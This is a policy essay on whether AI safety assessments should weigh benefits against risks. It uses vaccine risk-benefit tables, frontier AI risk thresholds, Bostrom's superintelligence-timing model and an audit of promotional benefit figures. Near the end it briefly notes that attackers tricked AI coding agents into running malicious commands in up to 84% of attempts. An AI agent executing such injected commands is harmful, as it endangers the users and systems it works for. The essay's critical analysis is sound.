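This works best for a program like Firefox, where more than 100 people contributed code to the repairs. Many smaller projects have nobody to do that work. Some users are also slow to install repairs, which is partly why Mozilla usually keeps the details of a flaw private for several months. Mozilla warns that if AI writes more of the world's code, programs may become too complex for people to understand, and new flaws could appear at least as fast as AI finds the old ones.

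Benefits and risks also affect each other. Repairing a software flaw prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. The Panel mentions a flaw that sat unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Repairing it is worth far more when attackers also have AI than it would be if only human experts might find it. A bigger threat therefore makes the defence more valuable, and a net figure for benefits and risks in one month is a poor guide to the next.

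AI both increases and reduces the risk by large amounts, and the net effect is currently unknown. The Safety Report already covers AI defences alongside AI attacks, and the same reasoning applies to medicine.

### Why growth forecasts stay out

A benefit counts towards net risk only if it reduces the harm in question and can be measured in the same units as that harm, such as missed cancers or successful break-ins. A forecast of national income meets neither condition, so none of this justifies adding a chapter on economic growth.

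Growth may reduce almost every harm over decades, because richer countries can afford better hospitals and safer networks, but a tobacco company could make the same argument about the taxes it pays. Growth also reduces a particular harm in this way only if it happens, the money reaches a government, and the government spends it on that harm. The Panel's forecasts of growth alone differ by a factor of ten, so a net figure that included them would combine measured harms with a guess about benefits.

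Job losses are the hardest case to judge. A report that covers them should also cover the jobs that AI creates, because those reduce the same harm. The Panel cites a relative fall of about 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. Extra national income would not belong beside these figures, because an economy can grow while the people who lost their jobs stay unemployed.

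The test can still go wrong if someone defines the harm too broadly. If the harm is "missed adenomas", only software that affects colonoscopies counts. If it is "cancer deaths", every AI system that might help develop a cancer drug also counts, and if it is "poor health", almost anything does. A company that wanted its product in the report could keep widening the definition until it covered the product. To prevent this, the experts should first define each harm as narrowly as they would if no benefit were at stake, then look for what reduces it.

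### Gross and net together

A net figure can hide who is harmed. Suppose AI prevents 100 frauds against people with up-to-date phones and enables 90 against pensioners with old ones. The net effect is 10 fewer frauds, but a minister who saw only that number would not know that the pensioners were worse off. Similarly, Mozilla's repairs to Firefox protect users who install every update, while people whose devices no longer receive updates face the same attackers without those repairs.

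An assessment should report the gross figures along with the net one, and say who gains and who loses. A table with one row per use of AI would take little space.

| Use of AI | Harm it adds | Reduction in the same harm | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colonoscopy software | Detection with AI off fell 6 points in Poland, with no significant fall in Norway | From nothing to 8 points more detection with AI on in trials | Depends on the doctor and on how often the software is on |
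| Plain chatbot for maths | Exam scores 17% lower | None found | Harmful |
| Guarded maths tutor | None found | None found | No clear change |
| AI that finds software flaws | More attacks, number unknown | About 345 Firefox flaws found in a month's fixes | Unknown |

An average can mislead even when nobody is worse off. Across all the Norwegian doctors, detection rose from 29.7% without AI to 31.5% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. A hospital that saw only this result might decide not to buy the software. But the less experienced doctors improved by more than 7 percentage points, while the experienced ones did not improve. For this reason, Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving the software to trainees and early-career doctors first.

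## Whether a risk can be called acceptable without counting benefits

One argument for covering benefits in a safety assessment is that ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and whether a risk is tolerable depends partly on what people gain. On this view, an assessment that leaves out benefits cannot establish whether anything is safe. For example, a hospital that knows how many growths its doctors miss with and without colonoscopy software still has to decide whether the remaining misses are acceptable.

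This argument is right, but it shows that an assessment should cover benefits only if it has to say whether something is safe. The Safety Report only estimates risks, so the argument does not apply to it. The argument does apply to an official who reads the report and then declares a model safe enough to release. That official needs either evidence about benefits or a limit that somebody else set with benefits in mind. Drug regulators mostly use evidence about benefits, and aviation regulators mostly use such limits.

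### One vaccine at different ages

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines for the European Union. According to EMA's *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine*, a page from April 2021, the EU approves a vaccine because its benefits outweigh its risks for a person who might be exposed to the disease. EMA therefore has to count benefits to reach its verdict.

That spring, EMA considered a rare side effect of the AstraZeneca vaccine, Vaxzevria. About one in 100,000 vaccinated people developed unusual blood clots together with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. The European Commission asked for a breakdown by age. In response, EMA's *Interim Opinion of the Committee for Medicinal products for Human Use* (2021) compared the clots with the hospital admissions, intensive care admissions and deaths that the vaccine prevented. The committee tried several assumptions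 about how well and how long the vaccine protected people. It also estimated the clots in two ways, from reported cases alone and with an allowance for unreported cases. The benefits rose with age and with the infection rate.

The clearest figures come from *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021), a set of charts by the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication at the University of Cambridge. The centre compared blood clots with intensive care admissions because it considered them similarly serious. It counted admissions over 16 weeks and assumed that the vaccine prevented 80% of them.

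| Age | Serious clots per 100,000 people | Intensive care admissions prevented, low infection rate | Medium rate | High rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 31.0 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 41.3 | 127.7 |

The low rate is 2 infections a day per 10,000 people, roughly Britain's rate in March 2021. The medium rate is 6 a day, roughly the rate that February, and the high rate is 20 a day, the rate at the peak of the second wave. The vaccine's harm exceeded its benefit only for people in their twenties at the low rate. At February's rate, the benefit was greater for them too.

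A report that covered only harms would contain only the column on clots. Readers would learn that the risk of clots was highest for the youngest adults, which is useful. But the column is the same at all three infection rates, so it would give readers no reason to decide differently in January than in March.

The answer also depends on the period over which people count the benefit. As the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication points out, the vaccine can cause a clot only around the time of the injection, while the benefit adds up for as long as the protection lasts. At March's infection rate, the benefit to people in their twenties would match the risk after about 22 weeks.

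The clot estimates by age also had a "high level of uncertainty", according to JCVI (2021), the committee that advises the British government on vaccines. Tsirtsakis (2021), in *Benefits of AstraZeneca overwhelmingly high despite increased clotting risk*, reported that EMA put the rate at 20 per million for people aged 20 to 49, about double the British estimate. With that rate in the table, the vaccine clearly causes more clots than it prevents admissions among people in their twenties at the low infection rate (2 clots per 100,000 against 0.8 admissions), and the two are almost equal at the medium rate (2 against 2.2).

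Counting deaths can give a different result from counting intensive care admissions. In *Benefits and risks associated with different uses of the COVID-19 vaccine Vaxzevria*, Tran Kiem, Andronico and colleagues (2021) modelled the vaccine's use in France from May to September 2021. Giving it to people aged 55 and over would prevent 355 deaths from Covid in that group and cause 3 from clots. Offering it to all adults would prevent 4 deaths among people aged 18 to 29 and cause 12. Yet in every age group it would prevent more intensive care admissions than it would cause. The results differ for young adults because those with Covid are much more likely to need intensive care than to die, while Tran Kiem and colleagues assumed that 30% of clot patients would die.

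For some groups, the evidence could not show whether the benefits outweighed the risks, even after someone had chosen a measure. *A Quantitative Benefit–Risk Analysis of ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccine among People under 60*, an Italian study of the AstraZeneca vaccine, estimated 0.70 deaths prevented for every death caused among people aged 20 to 29. The uncertainty interval ran from 0.27 to 2.11, so the vaccine might have caused anywhere from about half to nearly four times as many deaths in that group as it prevented.

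EMA kept its view that the benefits of AstraZeneca's vaccine outweighed the risks for adults of all ages, and said that its age breakdown was not an assessment of that balance. It left national authorities to decide how to use the vaccine, taking into account their infection rates and their supply of other vaccines. Australia's advisers recommended Pfizer's vaccine for people under 50, and many European countries restricted AstraZeneca's to people over 55 or 60, or suspended it.

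So the agency decided on the licence, published figures on harms and benefits for others to use, and left decisions about use to governments. The figures are a good model for a balanced assessment because they put both sides in comparable units and come with no recommendation to health ministers. They were also much easier to produce than figures for general-purpose AI would be, because a vaccine has only one purpose.

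In *Utilising the Benefit Risk Assessment of Vaccines (BRAVE) toolkit*, Gonzalez Dorta, Verbeeck and colleagues (2025) later looked back at the vaccine's use in Europe up to the end of 2021. They estimated that every 100,000 doses had prevented 261 deaths and 184 intensive care admissions, and that the benefits outweighed the clots in all age groups. EMA funded the study and helped to design it. This does not show that the countries with age limits were wrong, because the study covered a whole year of actual infections, and those countries had to decide without knowing how infections would develop over the rest of the year.

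### Limits set in advance

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how regulators in several industries judge risks against fixed limits instead of adding up benefits. Under American aviation rules, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flying. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year for each plant, and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

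Many industries handle the range between two such limits with a rule called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). A company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, meaning the extra safety. The amount of electricity a power station produces is not part of this comparison, so a very useful plant and a barely useful one face the same test.

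These limits seem to refute the argument that a safety judgement must consider benefits, but Koessler and colleagues answer that regulators consider benefits earlier, when they set the limits. They read the common guidance that benefits cannot excuse a risk above the unacceptable limit as advice about applying a limit. In their view, whoever sets the limit should always consider benefits, and can make it less strict when the benefits are greater.

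Regulators have set risk limits in several ways. Some looked at the risks people already accept in everyday activities such as driving. The US nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor in generating electricity. Maritime regulators divided airlines' revenue, as a measure of aviation's benefit to society, by the number of aviation deaths, and applied the same ratio to shipping.

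But most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Many set the same limit on an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. A copied limit reflects the benefits of the industry it came from, if anyone counted them. Limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion, according to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite. Differences in benefits are unlikely to explain a 100,000-fold range.

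An inspector can call a risk acceptable by applying a limit, without looking at benefits. But if nobody considered benefits when setting the limit, the inspector's verdict has little to do with what people would tolerate.

### Thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues propose the same approach for frontier AI. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, a threshold might prohibit a system from raising the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Companies had instead begun to use capability thresholds, which are the levels of model capability at which extra safeguards become necessary. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but they are only a rough guide to risk.

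The proposal combines both kinds of threshold. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most a one in 100,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Experts then work out how a model could contribute to such an attack, and judge that a model able to correct a novice's laboratory mistakes would exceed the limit unless it had safeguards. The company tests its models for that ability. The testers do not need to consider how much it would help vaccine researchers, because the regulator should have done so when it set the limit.

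Companies have a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk they find is acceptable, and a list of benefits would make that easy. Setting the limit before they assess the risk makes it harder, although it also gives them a reason to produce low estimates.

Koessler and colleagues weaken this protection themselves. They would let a company keep a capability threshold after discovering that it no longer holds the risk within the limit, if the capability brings substantial benefits. The company would be weighing benefits after seeing the risk estimate, which the advance limit was supposed to prevent. They want this flexibility because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to dictate decisions. But estimates of AI's benefits are often unreliable too, and a company is more likely to overlook an error that lets it release its product. Koessler and colleagues would ideally have regulators set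 the limits, since outsiders bear much of the risk.

At the time, many frontier AI companies seemed to consider benefits to society in their decisions, but none appeared to have a clear limit on the risk it would accept. Google came closest with its 2018 principles, which said that where there was a material risk of harm, it would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Under this rule benefits count, but Google decides how much. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They remained free to define those thresholds by capabilities or by estimates of risk.

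The EU has since published its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Bengio chaired one of the working groups named on its safety and security chapter, and Anderljung was vice-chair of another. Signatories commit to specify in advance which systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models) they will accept, and to decide on that basis whether to develop, release or use a model.

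According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, each company chooses the level of risk it finds acceptable. Its criteria must be measurable and based on capabilities, and it cannot loosen them just before a release. It is supposed to release a model only when all systemic risks are at acceptable levels.

Under the Code, a company may consider a model's usefulness when it chooses the level of risk it will accept, but it should then hold back any model that exceeds that level, however useful. Koessler and colleagues recommend this order. But the Code lets the company that will earn money from the model choose how much risk to accept, whereas a public agency decides whether a vaccine's benefits justify its risk.

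### What a ban costs

Suppose a regulator bans any health app that causes more than 7 deaths a year. A triage app, which tells people whether to go to hospital, causes 10 deaths a year through bad advice and prevents 100 by spotting emergencies. A diet chatbot causes 5 deaths and prevents none. The regulator bans the triage app and approves the chatbot. As a result, 95 more people die each year than if it had made the opposite decision.

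This is why some people want to count a forgone benefit, also called a missed use, as a harm. For the triage app, the net risk already includes the forgone benefit. The idea is useful when the lost gain is of a different kind from the harm. For example, a banned translation tool would have saved immigrants time filling in forms. Those hours can't be subtracted from the harm of the tool's dangerous mistakes, but an official considering a ban should still know about the lost time.

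Many people also see a difference between dying because of the app's advice and dying of a heart attack that the app would have spotted, and calling both of them harms can hide that difference. Tran Kiem and colleagues make a similar point about vaccines, where the choice is between a possible severe side effect from a preventive injection and a hypothetical illness at some unknown time. They do not think comparing deaths can capture everything in that choice. Reporting the gross figures beside the net one lets readers see the two kinds of death separately.

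The argument from forgone benefits is most extreme when the benefit is a much longer life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, asks when humanity should build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considers only the interests of people already alive, and compares building it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". All of these people will eventually die, and a successful superintelligence might postpone their deaths by centuries.

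Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well and none if it went badly. If *p* is the chance that it goes badly, building it gives them an average of (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *p* is below about 97%. Bostrom's simplest model also has a limit of up to 97%. His more complicated models allow for progress in safety research and for extra years being worth less and less. In these models, high chances of catastrophe are still often worth accepting, and for many settings the best course is to move quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

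The result depends heavily on the assumed benefit. The limit falls from 97% to 50% if success would give people 80 years instead of 1,400, and to 20% if it would give them 50. Nobody has observed an AI that extends life, so the benefit is hypothetical and very uncertain. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would be born later, none of whom would live if humanity went extinct.

A longer average life does not make a risk acceptable either. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view overall, but he thinks its implications are worth exploring as one part of a more complicated ethics. A scientific panel could report the results of such a model as a calculation with its assumptions listed, but using the model's limit on risk as the tolerable level would be misleading.

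### Choosing what to compare with

The triage app prevents 100 deaths only if nobody else would have spotted those emergencies. If a telephone line with nurses would catch 95 of them, the app prevents only 5 deaths and still causes 10, so the ban saves a net 5 lives.

The same problem came up with the AstraZeneca vaccine. The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication noted that people might reasonably prefer an equally effective vaccine without the clots if it were available immediately. If they had to wait for it, they would need to count the risk of catching Covid while they waited. Tran Kiem and colleagues assumed that other vaccines would not replace unused AstraZeneca doses, and said that the benefits would fall substantially if they did. In a country with few other vaccines, restricting AstraZeneca could lead to many more deaths than in France.

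With AI, the alternative is often another company's model. For dangers that exist without a given model, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring how much the model increases the risk rather than the total risk. But they point out that the baseline is unclear. It could be a world without AI, a world with existing AI, or one that includes the models competitors are expected to release. If every company assumes that its competitors will be reckless, each can conclude that its own recklessness adds little risk.

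Benefits should be measured against the same baseline as harms. A company that says its model adds little risk, because a rival will soon release a similar one, should also admit that its model adds little benefit, rather than measure the benefit against a world without AI. Koessler and colleagues note that whoever sets a threshold has to decide which benefits count as well as which harms. If a threshold excludes job losses because they are an indirect effect, it should also exclude indirect benefits such as economic growth.

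The choice of baseline is a serious problem for anyone who quotes a single figure for lives saved, but less so for an assessment that names the alternative it compares against and, where that alternative is in doubt, gives a figure for each possibility.

### Delay and irreversible harm

A government can lift a ban later but cannot undo a catastrophe, which can be a reason to prefer delay. That reason does not apply to the triage app, because deaths from banning it would be as permanent as deaths from using it, and similar in number.

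A catastrophe is different because of its scale, and some regulators already treat large accidents more strictly than their expected deaths would justify. The Dutch nuclear rule allows a probability of at most one in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people, one in 10 million for one that kills 100, and one in a billion for one that kills 1,000. Each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, the accident has to be 100 times less likely. Koessler and colleagues similarly suggest a larger margin of safety for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse.

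This is a reason to demand more benefit for an extreme risk, but it does not make benefits irrelevant. Even in Bostrom's framework, which gives great weight to the harm of delay, waiting can be the better choice. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, roughly 0.75%, die each year. Suppose superintelligence built today would have a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. If it were delayed by a year, 0.75% of existing people would die before it arrived, so the delay would help existing people overall if it cut the chance of catastrophe to about 19.4% or less. This calculation ignores differences in how long people would live afterwards, but it shows that the choice depends mainly on how quickly a delay makes AI safer. Waiting is clearly worthwhile if a year of research reduces the danger by several percentage points, but not if people waste the year.

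### Gains and harms for different people

Even when an assessment makes clear who gains and who is harmed, the people harmed may ask why they should accept the risk. If the 100 people the triage app saves live in cities and the 10 it kills live in villages, the net saving of 90 lives does not give the villagers a reason to accept it.

The French model contains a conflict of this kind. Tran Kiem and colleagues expected 38,100 hospital admissions for Covid between May and September 2021 if all adults could have the AstraZeneca vaccine, and 42,400 if only people aged 55 and over could. Offering it to all adults would therefore avoid 4,300 admissions, partly because vaccinated young adults pass the virus to fewer people. But among people under 40, the vaccine would cause about 21 deaths from clots and prevent about 10 from Covid, so they would be taking a risk partly for the benefit of older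 people.

EMA's rules allow for both views without reconciling them. To be licensed, a vaccine must benefit the person who receives it. Once it is licensed, governments may also consider its benefit to the whole population. Scientists can calculate both benefits, but not how much risk a 25-year-old should take to protect a 70-year-old stranger.

Other regulators limit the risk to any one person as well as the risk of accidents that kill many people, so a large total benefit cannot justify exposing a few people to extreme danger. American oil and gas facilities face stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are especially vulnerable. Koessler and colleagues note that risk thresholds rest mainly on the idea of maximising overall welfare, but that regulators can also design them to reflect fairness and rights. Regulators can also make consent a condition of accepting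 a risk.

Consent is harder to obtain for AI than for a vaccine. A person offered a vaccine can refuse it, and most who accept it get some protection. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster using an AI-generated voice may never have used AI, and she cannot stop others from using it. Calling a model's risk acceptable because its users benefit would ignore the harm to her.

Bostrom's comparison with surgery has the same weakness, since a surgeon asks the patient first. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is one of the existing people whose lives Bostrom's models are meant to extend, but he is 58 and fears the race to superintelligence could kill him before he is 65.

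## Promotional content and the standard of evidence for benefits

Assessors who let a benefit offset a risk need a figure for the benefit, and such figures often come from people who sell the product. A drug regulator can demand a manufacturer's trial data and check them, but scientists who review published work on AI have no such power and depend on what companies, universities and journalists choose to publish.

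Promotional content means claims of benefit that somebody includes or frames to sell a technology, a company or a policy rather than to inform. A true claim can be promotional if the writer leaves out facts that would weaken the case, while a scientist's honest mistake is false but not promotional. Critics who fear that covering benefits turns an assessment into propaganda are predicting that promotional claims will get past the experts. The Preliminary Report is a good test of that prediction, because 40 experts wrote it under instructions to cover opportunities. Readers can trace four of its most striking figures on benefits towards the people who produced them.

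### AlphaFold's 3 million users

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives no reference for its statement that over 3 million researchers now use the predictions of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. The likely source is a post on the company's website, *AlphaFold*, in which Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) wrote that over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries had used its database, without explaining how they counted. Another Google DeepMind page, which may be older, gives the number as over 2 million. The Panel also changed "has been used" to "now used", which counts everyone who has ever used the database as a current user.

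The nearest thing to a check comes from the Innovation Growth Lab. In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) counted almost 2 million researchers behind 550,000 publications linked to AlphaFold 2, the version released in 2021. They started from three core papers and followed the citations outwards, so their total includes people who cited a paper that cited AlphaFold and who may never have opened the database.

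Google DeepMind's use of this study shows that accurate figures can still be promotional. Hassabis and colleagues call it an independent analysis. According to Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in Science*, the lab did the work on commission and with Google DeepMind's support, but kept full control of the method and the report. Hassabis and colleagues do not mention the support. They report that clinical articles are twice as likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold 2 as typical work in structural biology, the study of protein shapes. They leave out that the researchers who built on AlphaFold were no more likely to be cited in clinical articles, that these researchers published only 2.5% more papers, and that patents cited their work about as often as work building on other recent advances.

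The economists Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, give a clearer picture of what scientists gained from AlphaFold. They studied about 570,000 well-catalogued proteins, of which only 8% had a structure from laboratory experiments before AlphaFold's predictions came out in 2021. The predictions added little information about that 8% and a great deal about the rest, so they compared how research on the two groups changed. Basic research on the proteins without a laboratory structure grew by 15 to 40% relative to the others.

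They found no similar rise in early-stage drug research, although those data are noisy and omit experiments that companies keep private. The number of structures that laboratories determine by experiment also hardly changed. But Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49% more structures. Both results can be true if the most productive laboratories adopted AlphaFold first. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records to reduce the effect of such differences, but still describe their results as associations.

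By 2024, researchers were using AlphaFold's predictions as a starting point for over half of new structures with no close relative in the archive, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of Hill and Stein's paper. This is better evidence that AlphaFold benefits researchers than a count of visitors to a database.

The Panel gives no reference for its statement that AlphaFold has accelerated drug design, and Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* does not support it. *AI and science are colliding* suggests that five years may be too short for applications to appear, and that AlphaFold helps with only a small part of drug development.

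### Screening papers and running laboratories

The Panel writes that AI can cut the work of screening literature by "roughly 60% in some settings". In screening, researchers sort through hundreds or thousands of abstracts to find the few studies that belong in a review. The Panel's only reference for this claim is a 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues in the *Journal of Dentistry*.

The phrase "in some settings" is a fair warning, but readers cannot tell that the settings come from a single paper. The Panel also does not report how many relevant studies the researchers missed. Without that number, the figure for reading saved means little, because software can always save more reading if researchers accept missing more studies.

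The claim that self-driving laboratories produce more than ten times as much data also comes from one paper, which the Panel lists twice in its references under different numbers. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment and machines carry it out. Delgado-Licona and colleagues (2025) measured the performance of a system they built themselves. They credit the gain to "flow-driven data intensification", which means changing the chemical conditions continuously and measuring throughout, without waiting for each reaction to settle.

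The Panel's summary turned the tenfold gain into faster discovery, but the comparison was with earlier self-driving laboratories, not with human chemists.

### The triage test with 30 cases

The Panel's comparison of two medical assistants has the weakest source of the four. The Panel doesn't name the health app that scored 93% on "first-line patient triage" or the foreign product that scored 85%. It cites Scientific Computing World's *SberHealth's GigaChat-powered AI health assistant displays high diagnostic accuracy in tests*, whose summary line begins "SBER claims". Sber is the Russian banking group behind the app.

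Salmon (2025), in *GigaChat AI assistant achieves 93% accuracy in medical diagnoses*, describes a test run by AIRI, a research institute that helped to develop the assistant. AIRI picked 30 cases at random from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The assistant started with each patient's age, gender and symptoms, then questioned a simulated patient and requested medical tests. It diagnosed 28 of the 30 correctly, including a case of Whipple disease, a rare infection. Most people who need triage have common complaints, so puzzles from a medical journal are a poor test of the assistant's ability to triage.

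The 85% probably comes from Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reported the company's claim that its diagnostic system had solved 85% of more than 300 cases. According to Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, the company built its test from 304 cases in the same journal. Salmon writes that AIRI used a similar method but does not say that it ran Microsoft's system on the same 30 cases, so the two percentages may come from different tests.

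Even on the same exam, 30 cases would be too few to distinguish the systems. An assistant that is right 85% of the time would get at least 28 out of 30 by luck in about 15% of attempts. AIRI's researchers called the experiment exploratory and proposed a larger one. The Panel did not mention any of these cautions.

| Figure | Who produced it | What the evidence supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 million AlphaFold users | Probably Google DeepMind, by an unexplained method | By the company's count, over 3 million researchers have used the database at some time |
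| 60% less screening work | Chan and colleagues, in a dentistry journal | One paper reported a saving of about this size |
| Tenfold data throughput | The researchers who built the system | One automated laboratory collected over ten times as much data as earlier ones |
| 93% against 85% accuracy | An institute that helped to build one product and, probably, the maker of the other | Each system did well on published cases, and nobody has shown which is better |

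So the critics' prediction was partly right. The Panel included promotional claims, and by omitting the words "SBER claims" it made one of them look like a scientific finding. But it could have avoided this and still covered benefits, since a search for the original test would have exposed the problem.

### AI washing and growth forecasts

The Panel warns readers to treat headline figures on the use of AI with caution because of "AI washing", meaning false, misleading or exaggerated claims about what AI can do. It considers the problem especially bad when companies blame layoffs on AI. Two sentences later it writes that worldwide adoption has grown rapidly, citing a communication that OpenAI issued alongside a private funding round of $110 billion. The claim is true, but a company raising money is an odd source to cite straight after that warning.

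The Panel handles economic forecasts better, because it presents a conservative estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu alongside a forecast of 7% higher gross domestic product by the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The two measure different things, but they are far apart even allowing for that, and a reader who sees both will not mistake the bank's forecast for a settled result.

Elsewhere in the same passage, the Panel gives AI too much credit. It writes in the main text that forecasters expect AI to add about 1.2% a year to American productivity by 2030, but in a footnote it describes the same 1.2% as the economists' median forecast for total productivity growth. Productivity would grow without AI, so the two descriptions cannot both be right.

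### How independent researchers get benefits wrong

Researchers with no product to sell also publish unreliable figures on benefits. In late 2024, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper reporting that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials with an AI tool. Economists and journalists cited it widely, and *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), an essay from Google DeepMind, links to it. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings. A rule against company funding would not have excluded this paper, because the problem was the data.

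People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on software projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards they estimated that it had made them about 20% faster, so a survey alone would have wrongly shown a benefit.

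METR's later results suggest a speedup instead. In February 2026 it reported that programmers who returned from the first trial for a second one took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited programmers about 4% less, though both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld the tasks it would have helped with most. The earlier slowdown is therefore weak evidence about current tools, and trials can understate real benefits as well as expose false ones.

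A third mistake is to measure an early step and report it as the result. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. These are all genuine measurements, but somebody selling a coding tool would naturally quote the 180%. The Turkish pupils' practice scores had the same weakness, since they rose without any gain in the exam.

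### A benefit that researchers measured well

Research on breast cancer screening shows that all of these failures can be avoided. In Sweden, Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or, as usual, by two radiologists without it. They published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms.

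The women were randomly assigned to groups, so differences between the patients are unlikely to explain the result. The comparison group received the usual care, so the comparison shows what a hospital would gain by switching.

Gommers and colleagues also counted interval cancers. Software could increase the number of cancers found at screening by picking up growths that would never have caused trouble, but this would not reduce interval cancers. In the trial, interval cancers fell by 12%, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. The trial mainly tested whether screening with AI was worse than the usual method, and found that it was not. It did not measure whether fewer women die.

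The Panel cites this randomized trial of 106,000 women but gives none of its figures, writing only that radiologists have used AI to detect breast cancer earlier. Yet it gives exact percentages from a developer's test on 30 published cases. Choosing better among the sources it already had would have made its account of benefits more cautious and more convincing.

### Company claims in the evidence on risks

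Leaving out benefits would not have kept company claims out of the Preliminary Report, because the Panel also relies on them when it discusses risks. For example, it writes that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, and warns that this could speed up AI development and make loss of control more likely. The source for the 75% figure is a post by Google's chief executive about a conference for the company's cloud customers. The figure is plausible, but it comes from one company, in a message meant to impress buyers.

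Threat reports, in which companies describe how criminals or spies have misused their products, need the same care. In a passage on the dangers of open-source models, the Panel cites a 2025 Anthropic report about a hacking campaign, but the hackers used Anthropic's own model, Claude, which is not open-source. The report is good evidence that hackers misuse AI, but weak evidence about open models, which compete with Anthropic's.

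A company's admission that its product was misused is more believable because it reflects badly on the company. But the company also has a motive to publish threat reports, because they advertise its vigilance and the power of its models. Claims about software flaws are easier to trust, since outsiders can inspect the flaw and the repair.

Writers can quote the most dramatic result from laboratory tests of risks, as they can with the tenfold figure for materials research. The Panel reports twice that attackers tricked AI coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts, but never gives an average. It also gives no reference for its figure of 9% for harmful responses from chatbots used for mental health, so a reader cannot find out who judged the responses or what they counted as harmful. The number of AlphaFold users also lacks a reference.

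Forecasts of growth or catastrophe cannot meet the standard of a trial. The Panel prints competing growth forecasts, a practice that would suit risks too. Instead, it warns of catastrophe without estimating its likelihood or explaining that experts disagree about it.

Hospitals and schools can usually test a benefit on a small scale before they rely on it, but nobody can run a small trial of an engineered pandemic. An assessment can therefore reasonably require trials before describing a benefit as established, while accepting laboratory evidence of an extreme hazard.

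### A rule for sources and interests

Evidence for benefits can be strong, and the mammography trial is firmer than much of the Panel's evidence on risks. Where the evidence for benefits is weak, the problem is mostly the choice of sources. But benefits attract more promotion than risks do, so experts who cover them have more checking to do.

A ban on company sources would solve this but exclude too much evidence. Most misuse of a model is visible only to its developer, and the Panel complains that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. A ban would also have excluded Mozilla's count of the flaws it repaired in Firefox, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's study, which reports several results that its sponsor left out.

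A more workable rule would require experts to trace every figure, on benefits or harms, to the researchers who measured it. If those researchers gain from the result, the experts should say so in the same sentence as the figure. The experts should also explain what the researchers compared and what outcome they measured. Figures that come only from an interested party should stay out of the summary, where a minister will read them without the caveats.

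Under this rule, the Panel would have had to drop the triage comparison or describe it as two companies' tests of their own products. In the summary, the Panel could have replaced the figure of 3 million users with Hill and Stein's findings on basic research, and given the results of the Swedish trial. The rule would not have excluded the MIT paper, which had no obvious commercial sponsor. The protection against bad data is to give a finding little weight until a second group has examined the data or repeated the result.

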